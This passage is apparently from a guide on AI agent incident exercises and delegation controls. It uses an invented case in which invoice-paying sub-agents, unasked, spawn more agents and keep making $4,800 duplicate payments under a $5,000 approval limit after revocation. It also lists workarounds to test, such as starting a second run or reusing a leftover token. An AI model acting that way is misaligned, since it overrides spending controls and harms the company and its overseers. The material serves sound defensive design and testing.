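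A team gives a weak answer if it says "Stop everything and sort out payroll later" or "We can't touch anything until payroll has gone", because it hasn't looked for a way to stop only the invoice payments. A strong answer is "Finance will block the four tokens, or the four haulage firms if that's quicker. If neither works by minute 52, the chief financial officer will decide between a full halt and waiting for payroll."

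There is a case for letting payroll go out before halting everything. A full halt at minute 48 would limit the duplicate payments to $96,000. Waiting until minute 60 would allow two more rounds, at minutes 52 and 57, and add $38,400. That money would go to four firms the company deals with every week, which would probably return it, while a late wage payment could leave some employees unable to pay their rent. An immediate halt would be easier to justify if the money were going to an unknown account.

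Under the approach in *VERA*, the company would withdraw only the invoice agents' right to use the payment service and leave the payroll manager's right in place. Teams that withdraw several delegations at once also have to work out the combined effect, because a service with two sources of authority can continue after losing either one but not both.

### Inject 5: a quiet minute

"It is minute 63. The agent owner points out that the invoice agent's token expired three minutes ago, and wants to send an all-clear. Nobody has checked the bank since minute 61." The facilitator asks what must be true before the team can declare the incident over.

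For each of the seven sub-agents, the team should be able to show that the process has ended and that the payment service refuses the sub-agent's token. The team also needs to know whether any payments are queued. The bank's records would show four more payments at minute 62.

Checking the queues one at a time can mislead the team. Zhu and Wang describe a service that reports an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, while the receiving service reports an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives. Both reports are true, but a message is still on its way. They solve this by accounting for every message that passes between the two services. In the exercise, the finance manager could match each payment the company sent with one the bank received.

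A weak answer is "The token has expired and there's been no activity since." The agents pay every five minutes, so four minutes without activity don't show that they have stopped. A strong answer is "The incident isn't over, because four tokens are valid until minute 80 and we don't know what's in the queue. We'll report the queue's contents as unknown and check again at minute 70."

### Inject 6: getting the money back

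"It is minute 90. The payments have stopped because the tokens expired. Two of the haulage firms received instant payments and the other two received ordinary bank transfers." The facilitator asks how much the company can recover and what it has to do today.

The finance manager should be able to list the payments by method and settlement date and produce the original invoices with proof that the company had already paid them. The lawyer should have the four supplier contracts.

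Half the money, $105,600, went out as instant payments. The Federal Reserve's instant payment service settles payments within seconds at any hour, and the recipient's bank must make the money available immediately. Instant payments are irrevocable, which the Atlanta Fed's *How Do You Say Irrevocable* (2023) presents as a benefit because recipients can rely on the money. The company therefore has to ask the two firms to return this half.

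The other $105,600 went through ACH, the American network for ordinary bank transfers. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, allows reversals only for certain errors, including duplicate payments. A reversal must reach the receiving bank within five banking days of settlement, according to Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*. Each reversal must also match the original payment's amount, so the company would need 22 reversals of $4,800. It should ask its bank whether paying a months-old invoice again counts as a duplicate.

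A reversal may still fail. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) says the receiving bank does not have to process it and may return it if the account doesn't have enough money. The company's bank can also request the money back for any reason. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* (2024) says the receiving bank may refuse the request but must answer within ten banking days.

"The bank will reverse them" is a weak answer because it doesn't account for the instant payments or the receiving banks' right to refuse. A strong answer is, "We'll call all four firms this morning. We'll ask our bank to stop any transfers it hasn't sent and find out which of the others it can reverse. Legal will check the contracts and find out whether we need to tell the insurer."

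Each firm has received $52,800 too much, equal to 11 weekly bills. A firm that can't repay it at once could agree to send no bills for 11 weeks. The company would then lose little, unless the firm went out of business first.

### What discussion can't settle

The company should try five things on a test system with dummy bank accounts:

- whether stopping the parent also stops its sub-agents;
- how long the payment service continues to accept a cancelled token;
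- whether cancelling one token affects the others in the chain;
- whether payments already in a queue go out after a cancellation;
- whether finance can block the invoice agents without delaying payroll.

The time it takes to cancel a token can vary widely, even among one supplier's products. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security company ERNW, explains that an issued token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account. Microsoft has a faster mechanism, but ERNW found support for it in only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services it could check.

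ERNW then timed four services that support the faster mechanism, sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused one. SharePoint and Teams usually took 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so the times are rough. In the exercise, a five-minute delay would allow another $19,200 in payments.

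These tests used people's accounts, and agents may have a different kind of identity. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August post on instant revocation for service principals, which are identities for software. A company should therefore test the kind of identity its agents have, using the exact action its staff would take in an incident. Removing a role, for example, is not on Microsoft's list of events that trigger the faster mechanism, and ERNW did not test it.

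The exercise should test the queue separately. In a small set of trials by Zhu and Wang, an already scheduled action still went through in the three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew the authority behind it. It did not go through when the receiving service also had a block in place. If the payment service behaves the same way, the identity team can't stop a queued payment without finance.

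### Five findings

The findings below assume that the invented company held the exercise on 12 January 2027 and that its players gave mostly weak answers. Each finding has an owner and a deadline, as in any improvement plan. The last column adds a test of the change, because an owner can meet a deadline with a change that doesn't work.

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Test that would prove the fix |
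| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Stopping the invoice agent left seven sub-agents running, and the team had no list of them. | Agent owner | 26 January | Staff start the same eight agents on the test system and stop the parent. Within five minutes, an on-call engineer who did not build the agent names the other seven and shows that each has ended. |
| 2. Four sub-agents received fresh 60-minute tokens, so they could pay for 20 minutes after the parent's token expired. | Identity team lead | 12 February | A sub-agent created at minute 20 attempts a payment at minute 61, and the payment service refuses it. |
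| 3. The identity team could cancel tokens but could not show that the payment service then refused them. | Finance manager | 12 February | Four test agents attempt a payment every ten seconds while the identity team cancels their tokens. In ten runs, no payment goes out more than 60 seconds after the cancellation, including payments from the queue. |
| 4. The $5,000 limit applies to single payments, so $211,200 left the company without approval. | Finance manager | 26 February | Finance writes down a maximum total for one chain. Four test agents then submit payments of $4,800 each, and the payment service holds the first payment that would exceed the total. |
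| 5. The only way to halt payments also stops payroll, and only one person may use it. | Chief financial officer | 15 January for a deputy, 26 February for a separate halt | With the chief financial officer out of reach, the deputy halts invoice payments on the test system while a dummy payroll file reaches the test bank on time. |

The fifth finding has two deadlines because the company can name a deputy in a day, but building a way to halt invoice payments separately may take weeks. The third finding began with the identity team's console, but it belongs to the finance manager because finance runs the service that has to refuse the tokens. The 60-second limit in that finding's test is for the company to choose. When agents pay every five minutes, a minute's delay would let through at most one more round of payments, but agents that paid every second could do far more damage in that time.

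## Turning exercise findings into permission and approval rules

The owners of the five findings now have to change what the company's agents may do. During the exercise, sub-agents could create more agents, receive new tokens and split a large sum into payments of under $5,000, and nobody could cut them all off at once. The company can write a rule to address each of these problems. Some of the rules would have stopped all 44 duplicate payments, while others would have saved only about a third of the $211,200.

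### What a new agent may do

Under scope attenuation, a new agent gets only part of its parent's authority. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a protocol that enforces this with signed credentials. Every agent has an identity card that lists the most it may ever do. A registry signs the cards, and a trusted program called the kernel holds each agent's private key, so the agent can't sign anything by itself. Creating an agent takes seven steps:

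1. The parent asks the kernel for a new card and lists the permissions it wants on it.
2. The kernel verifies the parent's card and every card above it, up to the registry.
3. The kernel checks that the new permissions are a subset of the parent's.
4. The kernel checks that the chain stays within the company's depth limit.
5. The kernel generates a pair of keys for the new agent.
6. The registry issues the card, which carries the parent's signature and expires no later than the parent's card.
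7. The parent receives the card, and the system records which agent created which.

Step 3 requires that a new agent's card list only permissions that are also on the card of the agent creating it. This check happens every time an agent creates another, so no agent can hold a permission that the one at the top of the chain lacks.

In the exercise, the company could have used this to keep payment rights away from the sub-agents that read and matched invoices. The subset check alone would not have stopped the four haulage agents, because the paying sub-agent that created them was allowed to pay suppliers. A more precise permission would have stopped them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends that permissions specify the allowed operations as well as the tool, such as reading only certain rows of a database. If the paying sub-agent had been allowed to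 pay only invoices dated that week, every agent below it would have had the same limit, and a payment service that could see the invoice dates would have refused all 44 payments. A person should set such a limit in advance, because Xu and colleagues found that supervising agents made their workers' limits too narrow.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest separate rules for which permissions an agent may pass on. The paying sub-agent could then have kept its right to pay without being able to pass it on. The research harness described in *L3M* (2026) has three levels of permission for creating agents. An agent may create none, create only agents that end when the call that started them returns, or create agents that keep running. If a parent requests more access for a new agent than it has itself, the harness refuses the whole request instead of trimming it, which should make the attempt easier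 to notice in a log.

Both main designs are proposals. Zou and colleagues leave detailed proofs, speed measurements and deployment experience to later papers, and Tomašev and colleagues describe a framework for others to build. Zou and colleagues also exclude from their protocol's scope agents that attackers trick into misusing legitimate permissions. The exercise exposed the same gap without an attacker, because the haulage agents had valid permission to pay invoices and paid the wrong ones.

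### Limits on depth, number and time

Finding 1 was that seven sub-agents kept running and nobody had a list of them. Allowing only one generation of sub-agents would leave fewer to track. The invoice agent could still create its three helpers, but the paying sub-agent couldn't create the four haulage agents, so their 44 payments wouldn't happen.

The company has to choose this limit itself, because common defaults are too loose. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* and *Springdrift* (2026), which describes software for long-running agents, both set a default depth of three. That would have allowed the chain in the exercise, which had only two generations below the invoice agent. *AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes finer control, with a separate rule for each pair of agent types. The company could write a rule that lets invoice agents create paying agents but none that lets paying agents create others, and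 the system would reject any attempt by a paying agent to do so.

A depth limit doesn't fix the original mistake, though, because the paying sub-agent would still find the 52 old invoices and could pay them itself. If it started at minute 27 and worked at the pace of one haulage agent, it would make seven payments, totaling $33,600, before its token expired at minute 60. If it paid all 52 at once, the loss would be $249,600, more than in the exercise.

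Companies can also cap the number of agents. Reid and colleagues recommend platform-wide limits on how many sub-agents run at once and how often they call other systems. With a limit of five sub-agents, the three helpers would leave room for only two haulage agents, which would make 22 payments totaling $105,600.

Finding 2 was that the haulage agents' tokens outlasted the parent's by 20 minutes. If their tokens had expired with the parent's at minute 60, each agent would have made seven payments, one every five minutes from minute 27 to minute 57.

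4 agents × 7 payments × $4,800 = $134,400

That reduces the number of payments from 44 to 28 and saves $76,800. Shorter-lived tokens would save more. If the invoice agent's token lasted 30 minutes and no sub-agent's token could outlast it, only the four payments at minute 27 would go out, and the loss would be $19,200. But longer jobs would need their tokens renewed, and a failed renewal would interrupt legitimate work.

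### Checking authority again at each payment

Finding 3 was that the identity team could cancel tokens but could not show that the payment service then refused them. The remedy is for the service to check authority again at every payment.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the May 2026 joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre, CISA and four partner agencies, recommends that agents provide fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call and that a central system check each request. Reid and colleagues give the same advice and add that the check matters most after handoffs, delays and retries, when circumstances may have changed since the original approval.

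*AGENTCAP* describes one way to do such a check. The verifier starts with the agent making the request and works up the delegation chain. For each delegation, it verifies the signature, confirms that the permissions did not grow, and checks for a revocation. It never relies on an earlier result.

This would have helped at minute 40, when the identity team cancelled the invoice agent's token but the payments continued. At minute 42, the verifier would have traced the chain from a haulage agent through the paying sub-agent to the invoice agent, found the cancellation and refused the payment. By then 12 payments had gone out, so the loss would have been $57,600.

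The result also depends on what information the verifier has. If it checks only that the token is valid and the amount is under $5,000, it will accept all 44 payments, however often it checks. It also needs the original task's current status and a list of the invoices the task covers. OpenAI advises companies to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which in this case means in the payment service.

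### Cutting off the whole chain

At minute 25, the agent's owner stopped the program but did nothing else, and the first payments went out at minute 27. Cascading revocation, which cancels the tokens of every agent further down the chain, would have prevented every payment if the owner had used it then. A company can set up the stop button to cancel those tokens too.

At least one identity platform already does something similar. *xChk* (2026) describes a production system that stores each agent's parent. When somebody deletes an agent, the system revokes all of its descendants and their keys. Since deletion is the trigger, customers of such a platform should find out whether stopping an agent without deleting it has the same effect.

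Two minutes may not be enough, because with the five-minute delay that ERNW often measured for one Microsoft service, the payments at minute 27 would still go out and cost $19,200. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a revocation at a bank with ten agents and a three-level delegation chain. Even with the fastest method, about 15 operations went through on average while the revocation spread.

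Some designs cut off access automatically. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that work only as long as the parent agent regularly proves that it is still running. If the invoice agent had to do this every minute, the haulage agents would have lost access by about minute 26. The drawback is that sub-agents also lose access in the middle of their work if their parent crashes or finishes early.

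Tomašev and colleagues propose an automatic version, in which a monitor invalidates every active token in the chain when it detects suspicious behaviour. The alert about last quarter's invoices could have triggered this at minute 25. But a false alarm would interrupt a legitimate payment run, so the automatic version suits work that can wait an hour.

In Finding 5, the only way to halt payments also stopped payroll. Revoking authority along the delegation chain avoids this, because payroll is not part of the chain. OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest authority affected and then verify that they have contained the work further down the chain.

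### One budget for every agent in the chain

Finding 4 was that the $5,000 limit applied to each payment separately. A budget for the whole chain counts the spending of all its agents together. If that budget is $20,000, the four payments at minute 27 use $19,200. The remaining $800 is too little for a fifth, so the payment service holds every payment from minute 32 onwards.

The budget has to cap the running total of spending. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, puts a spending ceiling in each token, but the check at each action doesn't count earlier spending. If all four haulage agents had such a token with a ceiling of $20,000, each $4,800 payment would pass the check, and all 44 could go out. The protocol leaves tracking the running total to the software that runs the agents.

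*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how even a running total can go wrong when a reply gets lost. In the exercise, this could happen if one of the four payments at minute 27 got no reply. The software would record it as failed and return $4,800 to the budget, which would then show $5,600 and allow a fifth payment at minute 32. If the unconfirmed payment then completed, the chain would have spent $24,000 against a budget of $20,000.

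Their solution is to keep uncertain payments charged to the budget until the payment service either confirms them or proves that they never happened. A timeout does neither. At every moment, the parts of the budget must add up to the original amount:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

Money is in transit while it moves from one agent's share to another's. It is written off when nobody can ever find out what happened to a payment.

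Agents that lose contact with the shared ledger cannot tell whether the others have spent the rest of the money. Zhu and Wang prove that agents can safely keep spending in that situation only if each received its own share in advance. Dividing $20,000 among the four haulage agents gives each $5,000, enough for one payment, so the loss is again $19,200.

Zhu and Wang tested their design with a model checker and simulated crashes, but did not deploy it. They cite a catalogue of 63 cases in which deployed systems overran their budgets, so the problem already exists in production.

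The table gives the loss under each rule by itself, with the rest of the story unchanged.

| Rule | Duplicate payments | Loss | State of the mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new rule | 44 | $211,200 | |
| Sub-agents' tokens expire with the parent's | 28 | $134,400 | Proposed by Zou and colleagues |
| No more than five sub-agents at once | 22 | $105,600 | A setting in some agent software |
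| Full check of the chain at each payment, with the parent's token cancelled at minute 40 | 12 | $57,600 | Proposed in *AGENTCAP* |
| Shared budget of $20,000 | 4 | $19,200 | Research prototype by Zhu and Wang |
| Cascading revocation at minute 25 | 0 | $0 | In production, according to *xChk* |
| One generation of sub-agents | 0 | $0, unless the paying sub-agent pays the old invoices itself | A setting in some agent software |

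A company that can build only one of these soon should probably choose the shared budget. Revocation saves more in the exercise, but only because somebody noticed the problem two minutes before the first payment. The budget would limit the loss to $20,000 even if nobody noticed until Monday.

### Where a person should decide

A useful measure for placing approval points, from OpenAI's guide, is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. Before the exercise, the wholesaler might have put this at just under $5,000, because larger payments needed the finance manager's approval. For the whole chain of agents, it was at least $211,200. The guide doesn't mention sub-agents, so a company has to extend the measure from one agent to a chain itself. The closest advice, in the guide's list of failures to test, is to check that delegation has enforceable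 limits. The guide recommends response drills but doesn't mention tabletop exercises.

A company can require approval when an agent creates a sub-agent. *FactGate* (2026) describes a prototype in which a person approves every new agent's access to data, and all descendants share one allowance for how much data they may see. People therefore control how large the tree of agents grows. Under this rule, the invoice agent would need seven approvals on a Friday morning, and the sales director's briefings would need forty.

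Wang would let agents create sub-agents freely in a sandbox, an environment where outside controls prevent the harm in question. A sub-agent would need approval before it gets the power to do something irreversible. Wang proves that this rule allows every plan that would be possible if every new agent counted towards the risk limit, because only some of the agents created gain that power. The proof depends on the sandbox working. If reading customer records would itself be a serious harm, reading them needs approval too.

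Wang also gives each task a risk budget, δ. Every approval uses up an allowance a_i, which must be at least as large as the chance that the approved action causes serious harm. If the allowances never exceed the budget, then

P(any serious harm) ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … ≤ δ

A task with a budget of 1% and an allowance of 0.2% per approval could have five approvals, even if all the agents tend to fail together.

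However, the estimates have to fit the requests that people see. Suppose half of all requests are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance of causing harm, so the average chance is 1%. If the parent agent passes only the risky half on to people, each request they see has a 2% chance of causing harm, and an allowance of 1% is half of what it should be. Few companies could estimate such probabilities for a payments agent, and money is easier to count.

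In this exercise, a sensible compromise is to approve the three regular helpers once, when the company sets up the invoice agent, and to require a new approval for any other agent that can make payments. The finance manager would then have received one request, at minute 20. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination. A good request would read: "Create four agents to pay 52 invoices from last quarter to four haulage firms, for $249,600 in total?" A request to "allow four sub-agents" would leave out the details that give the manager reason to refuse.

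ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies want the people who design or operate a system, never the agent itself, to decide when it needs human approval. In the exercise, the company had set the $5,000 limit, but the agents still avoided every approval by making many small payments. The agencies warn that agents may create sub-agents in ways that operators can't always see. They would prohibit "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". It is unclear whether delegation with a timer and a record would still need approval, but for payments it is safer to assume that it would. The agencies recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so a company that followed their guidance strictly might not have a payments agent at all. They also tell organisations to test their incident response plans and teams regularly, but don't mention tabletop exercises.

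The agencies suggest that several agents could approve actions with moderate stakes, with a person added for high stakes. Approval by several agents is a weaker check than it sounds because models can make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If three agents approve a duplicate payment, they may all have missed the error for the same reason.

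Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long delegation chains. These are points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Within one company, only stopping to ask makes sense, because an agent can't pay damages.

Companies also have to decide which agents may ask for approval. In *Springdrift*, sub-agents report only to the agent that called them and can't contact a person, which prevents them from taking over the operator's attention. But an agent that passes on a request may leave out an important detail, so for a payment, the approval screen should take the amount and recipient from the payment service.

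The company then needs a place to record these decisions. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes a table with one row for each workflow and five decisions in each row. The table covers the work of security teams, but Zeltser says the same columns suit agents that pay invoices. No column covers sub-agents or exercises, so the row below, for the invented wholesaler, puts sub-agents under autonomy and exercises under the re-evaluation trigger.

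| Decision | Entry for the invoice agent |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Reads and matches invoices by itself. Pays this week's invoices of under $5,000 each until the chain has spent $20,000. May create three sub-agents, which may create none. |
| Accountable person | Finance manager |
| Gate | The finance manager or a deputy approves larger payments, a larger budget and any further agent that can pay. |
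| Residual risk | Up to $20,000 in wrong payments per run. The shared budget limits the loss. |
| Re-evaluation trigger | A new tool, model or payment method, or an exercise that finds a gap. The row expires on 30 June 2027. |

Filling in the row also shows that the budget applies to only one run, so an agent that could start a second run would get another $20,000. The company needs either a daily spending limit as well or a rule that only a person can start a run.

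Because the permission expires, somebody has to renew it even if nothing has gone wrong. Zeltser points out that each row also needs to be enforced, through the tools' settings or a manual check. Otherwise, the agent could still pay suppliers on 1 July, after its permission has expired.

### Slow approvals, workarounds and outside services

Approvals take time, and people often grant them without checking carefully. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they answered more prompts. If the wholesaler responded to the exercise by requiring approval for every payment, the finance manager would get 44 similar requests in 50 minutes and would probably approve many of them without checking carefully.

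The best approach is to rely mostly on limits that don't need a person's attention, such as expiry times and budgets, which work as well on the fiftieth payment as on the first. Reid and colleagues also recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers look at them and how often they refuse requests. Above the maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues would let low-risk work proceed without interruption and require a written justification when the stakes or the uncertainty rise.

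A badly chosen budget brings the problem back. The four haulage firms' genuine bills for one week also come to $19,200, so a $20,000 budget would leave almost nothing for other suppliers. The finance manager would have to raise the budget every Friday and would soon do it without checking. A better budget would be the total of this week's invoices that match an order. It would change each week without anyone's approval, and duplicates would exceed it once the genuine invoices had gone through.

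OpenAI acknowledges that strict limits can drive staff to unsupervised tools. An employee whose agent keeps stopping may paste invoices into a personal AI account instead. OpenAI recommends telling people which limit stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception. It also suggests starting with a narrow purpose and widening access as evidence grows that the limits work.

Unsupervised use is common. Zeltser cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 39% of organisations described their use of generative AI for security tasks as informal, with no policy. Loose rules for the official agent wouldn't necessarily bring back employees who use other tools without supervision. The company can reduce the danger by enforcing its limits at the payment service, so that they apply to any tool used to make a payment, but this doesn't protect data that employees paste elsewhere.

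The hardest objection to answer is that revocation may not affect work that outside services have already accepted. In their paper on revocation, Zhu and Wang propose letting such work finish, blocking it or attaching it to a new authority, but an outside provider may not support any of these options. Zou and colleagues propose a protocol that would revoke a parent agent and all its descendants at once, but this helps only with services that check the registry.

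A company can prepare by assuming that revocation will fail. It can route every outside request through its own gateway, which counts the amount against the budget before the request leaves, so the limit applies regardless of what the provider does. It can also give outside services tokens that work for only one payment or a few minutes, and have the contract state how quickly the provider honours a cancellation. Any remaining risks belong in the residual risk entry. For the wholesaler, these include instant payments, which nobody can recall once they are sent.

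### Retesting a changed rule

Before testing a new rule, the company should reproduce the old failure. Staff start the same eight agents on the test system with the old settings and confirm that 44 dummy payments go out. If only 30 do, the test system differs from the real one, and a later success there would be weak evidence that the new rule works.

Staff then change one rule at a time and compare each result with the prediction. The predictions are 28 payments with the new expiry rule, four with the shared budget, and none with cascading revocation at minute 25. A better result than predicted also needs an explanation. If no payments go out with the expiry rule, something else is blocking them, and the team still doesn't know whether the rule works.

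The next step is to run a normal week's work with all the new rules in place. The finance manager records how many genuine payments the system held, how long it held them, and how many approvals it requested. A rule that stops every duplicate but also half the genuine payments will be dropped within a month.

OpenAI advises testing plausible ways around a control as well as the intended path. For the invoice agent, testers could check whether it can:

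- start a second run with a new budget;
- ask another department's agent to make the payment;
- create a sub-agent under a type that has no limit;
- use a token that an earlier sub-agent left behind.

Reid and colleagues recommend causing faults such as delayed replies, malformed messages and unavailable sub-agents at the points where agents, tools and services connect. To test the shared budget, staff should drop the reply to one payment and check whether the money returns to the budget too early. To test revocation, they should disconnect the system that lists cancelled tokens. The payment service should then refuse payments, because accepting them would let a network fault undo a revocation.

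The test for finding 3 requires ten runs without a late payment, but a rule that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten independent runs about once in twenty attempts. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence, the company needs about 300 runs without a failure. Software can do these overnight with dummy payments. It should vary the timing, because repeating an identical run adds little evidence.

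The part of a rule that people carry out needs a different test. The deputy who can now halt payments should do so on the test system without help from the chief financial officer. The company can test the approval rule by putting a fake request for more agents that can make payments into the finance manager's normal queue. A new tabletop exercise is worthwhile if the change affects who decides or who has to talk to whom. It should use a different story, because players who remember the haulage firms will immediately ask for the list of sub-agents.

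Once the rule passes, its owner adds the test date and the versions of the model, harness and rule to the invoice agent's row. If any of these versions changes, the automated tests should run again before the agent makes another real payment. Tomašev and colleagues recommend writing permission rules as code, which lets a company compare versions and check them before use.
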